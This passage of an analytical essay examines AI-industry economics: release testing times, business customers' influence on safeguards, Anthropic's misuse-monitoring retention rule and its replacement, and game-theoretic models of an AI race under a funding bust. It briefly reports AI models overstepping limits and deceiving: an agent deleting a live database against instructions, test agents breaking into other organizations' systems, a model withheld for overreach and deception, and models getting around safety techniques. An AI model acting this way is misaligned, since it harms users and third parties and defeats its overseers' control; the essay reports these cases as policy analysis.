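The poor reviews of GPT-6.2 don't show that OpenAI rushed it. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred one of Anthropic's for coding, but that is a judgment about quality, not about how long OpenAI tested it. Extra caution could even make a model less popular, since some users would have found GPT-6.2 lazy if OpenAI had trained it to ask permission more often. Geekweek reports that the version for ordinary conversation refused slightly more harmless requests than before.

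### The missing record

The day after the release, OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements slow the pace of its launches. The pauses support that claim, but outsiders would need figures to check it, and few exist:

| Model | Reported time for outside tests | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Financial Times |
| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Financial Times |
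| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three days for Apollo Research, unconfirmed | MindStudio |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 22 days from first access to release for SecureBio | SecureBio |

These figures can't establish a trend, because they come from different testers with different tasks. A useful record would list how many days of access each outside group had for each release and whether it had the final version. It would also show which findings led to changes and whether managers had set the launch date before they saw the results. Researchers could then compare each company with its own average, as Rose did with airlines, and see whether testing gets shorter when cash runs low or revenue misses its target. They would have to account for rivals' launches, which may fall in the same weeks.

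The number of days spent testing could mislead on its own, since better software can do more testing in less time. Counting the serious faults that outsiders find after a release would help check whether testing had become less thorough.

Testers can't always supply this information. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before GPT-6 Astra, under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Mandatory audits could avoid that problem, but Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat such proposals in several states. Some of the figures may emerge first from the Raine family's lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned GPT-4o tests to a week to beat Google.

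## Do business customers push AI firms toward safety?

Businesses that buy AI push developers to fix failures that cost them money, such as leaked data and invented answers. They have much less reason to pay to protect outsiders. In 2026 Anthropic's business customers resisted a rule meant to catch people misusing its most capable models, and the company changed its policy within three months.

### The case for business customers

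A business that puts a chatbot in front of its own customers can face lawsuits, fines and bad publicity if the chatbot misbehaves, so it wants a predictable, secure and lawful product. People with free accounts can do little about a bad product except stop using it, but a large company can have its security staff and lawyers question a supplier before signing a contract. It can also test a model on its own work and switch to a rival if the model is disappointing.

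Pressure from business customers seems to have won them some protections. In May 2023, Samsung barred its staff from using chatbots on company devices after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. That August, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for companies and promised not to train its models on their data. Within months, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the models' output.

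Business customers can also pay a developer enough that it doesn't need to sell ads. ChatGPT's ads bring in about $2.50 per weekly user a year, so a business that pays $1 million a year brings in as much as ads do from 400,000 weekly users. More than 1,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*.

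OpenAI's recent decisions fit this argument. It shelved erotica partly to protect its reputation with business customers. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's overreach and deception, problems a business would soon notice.

### Who pays Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its finances on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Computing costs equaled 55% of revenue, down from 201% in the first half of 2025. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion, though more than $1 billion of interest on its cash presumably helped. Anthropic could therefore operate without ads or new money from investors, at least for those six months.

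Businesses accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in October 2025, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that usage charges brought in $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions.

AI companies that charge by use have an incentive to make models write longer answers and agents take more steps. A consultant quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) had a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. But businesses can object when they see the bill, a warning that people who spend too long on an ad-funded chatbot don't get.

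Anthropic's largest customers have a great deal of power over it. Five of them provided roughly 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Since thezvi puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, those five paid about $1.7 billion each on average. Many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. In 2025 Anthropic also made 47% of its sales through Amazon and Google, which are also its investors, suppliers and rivals. Companies this large can demand changes, but they will demand changes that serve their own interests.

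Selling to businesses doesn't remove the incentive to please individuals either. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic calls its consumer business a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home ask for it at work. Anthropic also says in the filing that the effects of regular use on mental health and social behavior are "not yet fully understood".

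At the start of 2026, OpenAI got about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. By mid-August businesses provided most of it, months earlier than the company had expected, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC reporting. In July, consumer revenue grew by 20% and business revenue by 32%. But OpenAI kept expanding its ads in the same months, so the new business revenue has not replaced advertising.

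### Did caution win the customers?

Anthropic has a reputation for caution and sells mostly to businesses, but this doesn't show that either caused the other. Businesses may have chosen Anthropic because it seemed careful, or it may have become more careful to keep them. They may also have chosen it mainly because its models could write code. Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* attributed much of Anthropic's early growth to demand for code generation.

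Anthropic's ownership and governance could also explain its caution. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of shareholders. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. These arrangements would allow the company to be careful even if it had no business customers.

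OpenAI's growth suggests that safety incidents matter less to buyers than optimists assume. Forlini reports that the company's run rate from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, agents OpenAI was testing broke into other organizations' systems. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, credits the faster growth to new products such as GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work. Buyers clearly didn't desert the company, though sales might have grown even faster without the break-ins.

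### Reliability and safety

A product is reliable if it does what the buyer expects, and safe if it doesn't harm the buyer or anyone else. The two often go together. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's files is both unreliable and unsafe. But a model that competently follows a criminal's instructions is reliable and unsafe, and one that refuses a chemist's legitimate question is less reliable but may be safer.

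Customers are better at detecting some failures than others, and they don't always bear the cost:

| Failure | Who is likely to notice, and when | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | The business or its clients, often within days | The business |
| Leaked data | The business, sometimes after months | The business and the people in the data |
| Destructive actions by an agent | The business, almost at once | The business |
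| Hacking with the model's help | The victim | The victim, which may also be a customer |
| Emotional dependence | The user's family, often late | The user |
| Help with making weapons | Perhaps nobody before an attack | The public |
| Loss of control (a model acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can stop it) | Perhaps nobody in time | Potentially everyone |

Buyers can get the first three problems fixed quickly. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. After he complained publicly, Replit's chief executive apologized within days, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

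Weapons misuse is different because a customer gains so little by preventing it. In a hypothetical example, a company can turn on two safeguards, each of which would cost it $100,000 a year in delays and refused requests. It would bear all the damage from a deleted database but only one ten-thousandth of the damage from an attack on the public:

| | Safeguard against deleted data | Safeguard against weapons misuse |
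|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the yearly chance of an incident | 4 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage from one incident | $20 million | $50 billion |
| Average damage prevented per year | $800,000 | $5 million |
| Average saving to the company | $800,000 | $500 |

The company would accept the first safeguard and refuse the second, even though the second prevents about six times as much damage. The developer also has reason to prevent an attack because it could lose customers and face lawsuits afterward. But that incentive is weaker if investigators can't trace the attack to the developer's model, and it is limited because the developer can't lose more than it is worth.

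A dispute about rare disasters had no visible effect on Anthropic's sales in 2025. That May, the company released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define the next danger level first, including its warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the next level. Some customers may have complained in private, but Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $3 billion at the end of May to more than $5 billion in August.

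Inspecting models doesn't help customers much with these dangers either. A bank can count how often a model gets loan terms wrong, but it can't easily tell whether the model would help a terrorist or hide its goals. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". Customers see less than the developer does, so they are unlikely to measure this any better.

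### When customers resisted a safeguard

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping the prompts and replies of everyone who used its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days to catch attackers who spread their work over several conversations. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described the problem in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and each question can look innocent unless the developer can compare them.

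Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. The new rule overrode those agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, and applied even to customers who used Claude through another company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocked requests to the two models from anyone who had not agreed to share data.

Customers in regulated industries had good reason to object to Anthropic's data retention rule, because banks and law firms must control who sees confidential records. In August, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that the rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it. A week later, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping customers' data. Anthropic dropped the rule in September, less than three months after introducing it, according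 to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

It developed the replacement with more than 100 customers and released an early version on November 23. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes how it works:

1. The customer stores 30 days of prompts and replies in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys.
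2. Anthropic's software occasionally scans them for signs of a sophisticated attack, for 15 minutes at a time.
3. If it finds something suspicious, it sends the customer an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the data.
4. The customer decides how to respond.

This is better than no monitoring, and it may catch more misuse than a rule that drove customers to other models. It works best when an outsider has stolen a customer's password, since the customer then wants to catch the intruder. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, because Anthropic has to rely on the customer to investigate itself. Anthropic could presumably still cut off a customer that kept setting off alerts.

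The transition was riskier than the final design. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promised eligible customers that it would keep none of their data from Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. The month before, it had called retention "essential" for detecting these attacks. Customers therefore won better protection for their secrets, but the public temporarily had less protection from misuse.

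Customers are probably most likely to push for safeguards that also protect outsiders when the risk is hacking. Anthropic consulted the security chiefs of the largest US banks, which are targets for hackers and so have a reason to want good detection. No comparable group of customers expects to be the main victim of a biological attack.

### What buyers ask for

Surveys of buyers give mixed evidence, and companies with a stake in the results pay for many of them. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 US technology managers in 2024. Asked why they switched models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. Because the survey combined security with safety, the 46% could include managers who worried about data leaks but not about models helping people build weapons. The result therefore appears to give only limited support to the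 idea that business customers push AI firms toward safety.

Another Menlo survey, of about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025, suggests that buyers may not switch suppliers readily. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo concluded that performance mattered more than price. A supplier can probably survive some mistakes if its next model is good.

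Software contracts usually cap what the supplier owes a customer at about a year's fees, so a serious failure can cost the buyer far more than it recovers. Some contracts also impose duties on the customer. Anthropic's contract for schools, for example, requires the customer to follow its usage policy. Such terms can protect people outside the contract, but the developer, rather than the customer, imposes them and has to enforce them.

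Many large buyers ask for an independent audit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires a company to have procedures for identifying and managing the risks of its AI. Anthropic was certified in January 2025. To certify a company, an auditor checks its procedures but doesn't test whether a particular model is dangerous. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a startup that arranges insurance, also requires technical tests.

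### Courts and insurers

Courts can give businesses more reason to want accurate chatbots by making them pay for the chatbots' mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could fly first and claim a discount for bereaved travelers afterward. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

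The sum was tiny, but the decision gave companies a reason to check their chatbots' answers. It also held the airline liable, so an AI developer is affected only if its business customers demand a better model or ask it to share the cost. Similarly, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government in 2025 for an A$440,000 report that was written with the help of AI and contained invented references.

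Insurers could price these risks by charging less to cover a well-tested model, which would reward the business that chose it and, indirectly, the developer. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. These policies suit failures that are common enough to measure, such as wrong answers.

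Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion may make a business more careful by leaving it to bear the loss itself, but it also removes an outside expert who would have checked the product and priced the risk.

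Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe. Payout limits also weaken the incentive for safety. If a policy pays at most $50 million, a $50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $50 million one, so the premium reflects almost none of the harm to outsiders.

### Fewer refusals, lower prices, smaller budgets

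Business customers want some things that make AI less safe, such as fewer refusals. Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering some questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model. Forrester reports that Anthropic told customers this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a security firm or drug company would presumably run into it far more often.

Customers also want agents to work without constant supervision. Anthropic's coding tool has an option that skips requests for permission, and the option's name includes the word "dangerously". The demand is reasonable, because an agent that asks before every step saves its user little time, but an unsupervised agent's mistake can do more damage before anyone notices. Customers want new models quickly, too. Snowflake, a data company that sells access to Claude, praised Anthropic's new safeguards because they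 would let its customers run the most capable models "from day one". A developer that spent another month testing would disappoint such a partner.

Selling through partners may make misuse harder to prevent. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic checks customers' identities less consistently in some sales channels than in others. Customers may also avoid a supplier because it has kept a safety limit, as Anthropic fears after its dispute with the Pentagon. Government contracts themselves bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

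A bust would probably make price more important. Businesses were already complaining about their AI bills in June 2026, when Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of customers switching to cheaper models was "existential". Some of those models are open, so customers can download them and run them on their own computers. The developer then can't monitor how they use the model or withdraw it if it proves dangerous. A business could switch to one of these models without losing reliability, but outsiders would be less protected.

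Smaller budgets might also make buyers more careful. A company that can afford only one AI supplier has more reason to choose a proven one, and it may cancel experimental agents before it gives up a tool that works. That would favor reliable products, but buyers would have no new reason to pay for safeguards against weapons misuse.

A fall in demand would quickly hurt Anthropic's finances, because its customers mostly pay by use while many of its computing costs are fixed. If its revenue in the first half of 2026 had been a quarter lower and its costs the same, its operating loss would have been about $4.8 billion instead of $693 million. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could have covered such losses for years without giving in to customers. But it changed its data rule while revenue was still growing fast.

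## Would a bust ease the race between frontier developers?

A bust would probably delay the most capable AI models, but it could make the race between their developers either safer or more dangerous. In economic models of the race, the danger depends on how many developers survive, how much money each has, how much the winner expects to gain and how far ahead the leader is. A bust could change all of these, with some changes reducing the danger and others increasing it. In late 2026, OpenAI struggled to raise money while Anthropic raised a record sum, whereas optimists assume a bust would slow developers generally.

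### Five changes that need not go together

| What a bust could change | How that could lower the risk | How that could raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total money | Developers buy less compute and progress slows | Safety research loses funding too |
| Money per firm | Each firm trains fewer large models | A firm may cut safety before it cuts speed |
| Number of firms | Survivors have fewer rivals to beat | A failing firm may gamble before it closes |
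| Expected prize | Arriving first is worth less | A firm has less to lose from an accident |
| The leader's lead | A leader far ahead can afford to wait | A follower may take risks to catch up |

If weak developers close and sell their chips cheaply, the industry spends less, but each surviving developer may have more computing capacity than before. If investors abandon only the leader, its rivals catch up and the race becomes closer.

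### Winning by taking less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

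A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so *e* measures how much better it is to win than to see a rival win. The researchers call *e* enmity, but for companies it can also represent the commercial prize.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

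*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so fewer teams and a smaller prize both make the race safer.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. It chooses *s* = lead/*e*, which leaves the runner-up with no reason to cut its own safety and try to overtake. These are the results for four hypothetical races:

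| Race | Teams (*n*) | Prize (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Chance of disaster, nobody's capability known | Chance of disaster, everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams close | 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| The prize also halves | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 53% |
| The prize stays the same, but teams become more alike | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 83% | 88% |

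The last race has two fewer teams than the first but is just as dangerous, or slightly more so. When teams are nearly equal, a small cut in safety can decide who wins. A bust could bring teams this close if the leader could no longer outspend its rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues also note an exception to the rule that fewer teams are safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

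The model leaves out money and assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. The second assumption is a serious weakness, because it means that a struggling follower in the model can be careless without hurting anyone. In 2026, agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI got into other organizations' systems during testing, so a developer can do harm without winning the race.

### When more money makes firms safer

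*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. The firms divide scarce resources, including money, between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share into speed.

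Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster once AGI arrives reverses at a critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can put them into both safety and speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work. Above the critical number, extra resources must therefore increase the risk.

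A simplified race shows how this can happen. The equations below are an illustration, not the researchers' own. Each firm has resources *R* and spends a share *a* of them on speed, so it reaches AGI at a rate of *a* × *R* a year. The chance that its AGI causes a disaster is also *a*. A firm that builds safe AGI gains 1, every firm loses 1 in a disaster, and firms discount the future at a rate *r*. The expected value of the race to one firm is

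*R* × [*a*(1 − *a*) − the sum of *a*² over all firms] / [*R* × (the sum of *a* over all firms) + *r*]

Inside the first pair of brackets is the rate at which the firm wins safely, minus the rate at which anyone causes a disaster. The second pair accounts for how soon somebody wins. When each of *n* firms makes its best choice given what the others do, *a* solves

(3*n* − 1)*a*² − (*n* − 1 − 4*r*/*R*)*a* − *r*/*R* = 0

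In the table, *r* is 10% a year. When money is ample, a firm that had no rivals and spent everything on speed would take a year on average. When money is scarce, the firm has a tenth as much.

| Firms | Money per firm | Chance that AGI is a disaster | Average wait for AGI | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ample | 21% | 2.3 years | +0.18 |
| 2 | Scarce | 24% | 21 years | +0.14 |
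| 3 | Ample | 25% | 1.3 years | 0 |
| 3 | Scarce | 25% | 13 years | 0 |
| 5 | Ample | 28% | 0.7 years | −0.14 |
| 5 | Scarce | 27% | 7.5 years | −0.12 |

When money is ample, AGI arrives soon whatever one firm does, so extra speed mainly changes who builds it. Whether a firm hurries then depends on how many firms are racing, and the critical number is three. With two firms, one that holds back can still expect a fairly good outcome, so it can take more care. With five, a firm hurries because holding back probably means a disaster or a rival's victory.

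With five firms, all of them race even though each would be better off if AGI never arrived. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same when the number of firms is above their critical number. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so "they may as well participate". In *The Suicide Region* (2025), a separate model of the race to AGI, firms also race at an expected loss, and they stop only if they have to bear enough of the cost of ruin themselves. Making firms bear that cost would be less effective in a bust, because a company close to bankruptcy can't pay for much damage.

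In this example, even a tenfold cut in money changes the chance of disaster by at most three percentage points, but it makes the wait many times longer. The case for welcoming a bust therefore depends mainly on whether anyone uses the extra years well. Nobody knows the critical number for the real industry, so it is unclear whether firms short of money would spend a larger or smaller share of what they have on speed.

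### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up the race through the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three competing labs take 18 months to get through this period. If a common rule held them all to the pace that maximizes their joint value, they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

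Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Spending less delays its arrival, but gives researchers more time to learn how to make AI safe. Gan calls the resulting reduction in cumulative danger the value of a month, or *V*. A racing lab slows down until *V* falls to

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, and *π* is the commercial prize for winning as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning that prize. A common rule would keep slowing the labs until *V* fell to *r*.

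The two conditions differ for two reasons. A racing lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, which turns *r* into *Nr*. It also hopes to take the prize from the other labs, which adds the second term. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *κ* of 7.5% and *π* of one half, a racing lab will delay another month only if doing so cuts the danger by at least 8.3%. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25% is enough.

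A bust would alter several of these inputs:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Prize is 25% of what is at stake, not 50% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| An early arrival matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, with no more than 12 months of delay | 8% | 30 months | 47% |
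| Common rule without a limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Losing one of the three labs, or half of the prize's share, would do almost as much good as a common rule that allowed a year's delay. But a bust might also make arriving early matter more, for instance if investors funded only the winner.

More expensive capital pushes in the same direction. If investors wanted a 15% annual return instead of the 3% in Gan's calculation, the lab's threshold for accepting a month of delay would rise from 8.3% to about 11%. At a threshold of 10.6%, research already reaches 95% of compute, the highest share the model allows.

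In the model, compute doubles every six months, which a bust would probably prevent. By Gan's formula, if compute stopped growing at the start of the takeoff, three racing labs would need about 32 months instead of 18. The delay is large but much shorter than under the full common rule, and it would help only if safety research kept its funding.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and chose *κ* to produce that result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, and competition for the prize would explain an average of 44% of the gap instead of 65%. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* would lead the labs to spend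 half their compute on capability research.

### When only one lab slows down

A lab that runs short of money is in much the same position as one that holds back on purpose. Gan calculates that if one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a rule common to all three would bring.

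Even this assumes that the lab keeps spending the same share of its compute on safety, which a lab short of money may not do. If one lab slows down slightly, its two rivals also slow down when the prize is more than three times what a lab is worth without it, but speed up when the prize is less than that. The ratio is exactly three in the baseline, so a bust that shrank the prize could make the rivals speed up.

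Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. According to UChicago Harris, their model implies that if a company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can benefit all of them. A shortage of money is a poor substitute for such a commitment, because rivals know the shortage may end with the next funding round.

### The White House Accord

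On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes the four layers of oversight it asks each company to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
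- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it says that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. The accord could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by racing harder and raise capability research to 75% of their compute. Without that response, the chance would fall further.

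His conclusion about speed is too strong as a prediction, because the model leaves out how audits work. An auditor who finds a serious fault can delay a release even if no rule limits the pace of research. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing because of faults found in testing. But the accord doesn't force a company to wait, and one that badly needed revenue could ignore its auditor without penalty.

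### Patience and trust

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two rival firms would slow down without a rule requiring it. In the model, the highest safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research advances. If either firm exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can race, pause or choose any speed in between, and can respond to what the other does.

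When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing by both is no longer a stable outcome, but "pacing" is, in which firms that are level stop at the safe limit and advance only as that limit rises. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster and firms discount future profits less. A bust could therefore make pacing harder by cutting funding for safety research and by making firms less patient, because a company that must satisfy investors this year cares less about profits it might lose five years from now.

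Pacing is also harder when firms can hide their progress. The longer a firm can keep a new model secret, the further ahead it can get before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that breaks away. AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point. The White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, which limits how much it can reassure a rival.

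*Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that would stop racing if and only if their rivals did. When they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop first. A bust that hurt some firms more than others could end such a contest quickly, because a rich firm may expect a poor one to stop soon and has little reason to stop before then.

### An experiment on falling behind

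All of these models assume that firms calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. But each unsafe move made the player more likely to suffer a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

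The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, and it didn't.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after seeing these results. The analyses covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player would make an unsafe move were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

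The evidence on falling behind is much weaker and doesn't fully support the paper's title. When both players had just played safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's first move, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. If the player's own last move had been unsafe, the estimates pointed slightly toward more risk when ahead.

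The experiment doesn't show how companies behave in a bust. The players were individuals who risked only their own winnings, and none of them was running out of money. Every race had two players and the same rules, so the results can't show whether weaker competition would have made people more careful. The result about imitation may matter more than the one about falling behind. If companies behave the same way, one desperate firm could make the others less careful.

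### Would a crash help people who want to slow AI down?

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects a crash to delay very advanced AI only modestly. He also worries about side effects, particularly on funding for safety research. Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the research program AI Safety Camp, is more hopeful and sees a crash as a chance to restrict AI companies while they are weak.

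The chips already in data centers would keep working in a bust, which supports Todd's view about timing. If their owner failed, another developer could buy or rent them at a lower price. Developers that have signed long contracts to pay for compute, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, would also save little by training fewer models. Existing compute can't sustain the pace forever, because chips age and each generation of models has needed more of them. A bust would therefore probably slow progress more after a few years than at first.

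Rich companies also limit how far a bust could slow the race. Google and Microsoft can fund a great deal of research with income from their other businesses, and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, could still borrow heavily in late 2026. If smaller developers failed, the remaining competitors would be the ones best able to keep spending.

Todd's concern about funding is reasonable, because some of the main donors to safety research own shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded many safety organizations, led an early investment round in Anthropic in 2021. But by early December 2026 Anthropic's shares had risen well above their offer price, so the squeeze had made donors like him richer on paper. A crash that also lowered Anthropic's share price would test Todd's argument properly.

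Ellen's argument assumes that restrictions are easier to pass when AI companies are short of money. Companies would have less to spend on lobbying, and people who had lost savings or jobs might be angry with them. But a government trying to revive the economy may not want to impose new costs on a shrinking industry. A crash could also convince voters that AI was never as powerful as its makers claimed, which would make the dangers seem less urgent.

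The events of 2026 so far give little support to Ellen's argument. The strongest calls for restraint came in September, before reports that OpenAI's sales had stalled and before technology shares fell sharply in November. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier, that other AI leaders soon backed him and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject. These calls followed the summer's break-ins and came while money was still plentiful, which suggests that alarming incidents can create an opening for restrictions without a crash. In November, Gan still described the voluntary accord as the industry's latest response.

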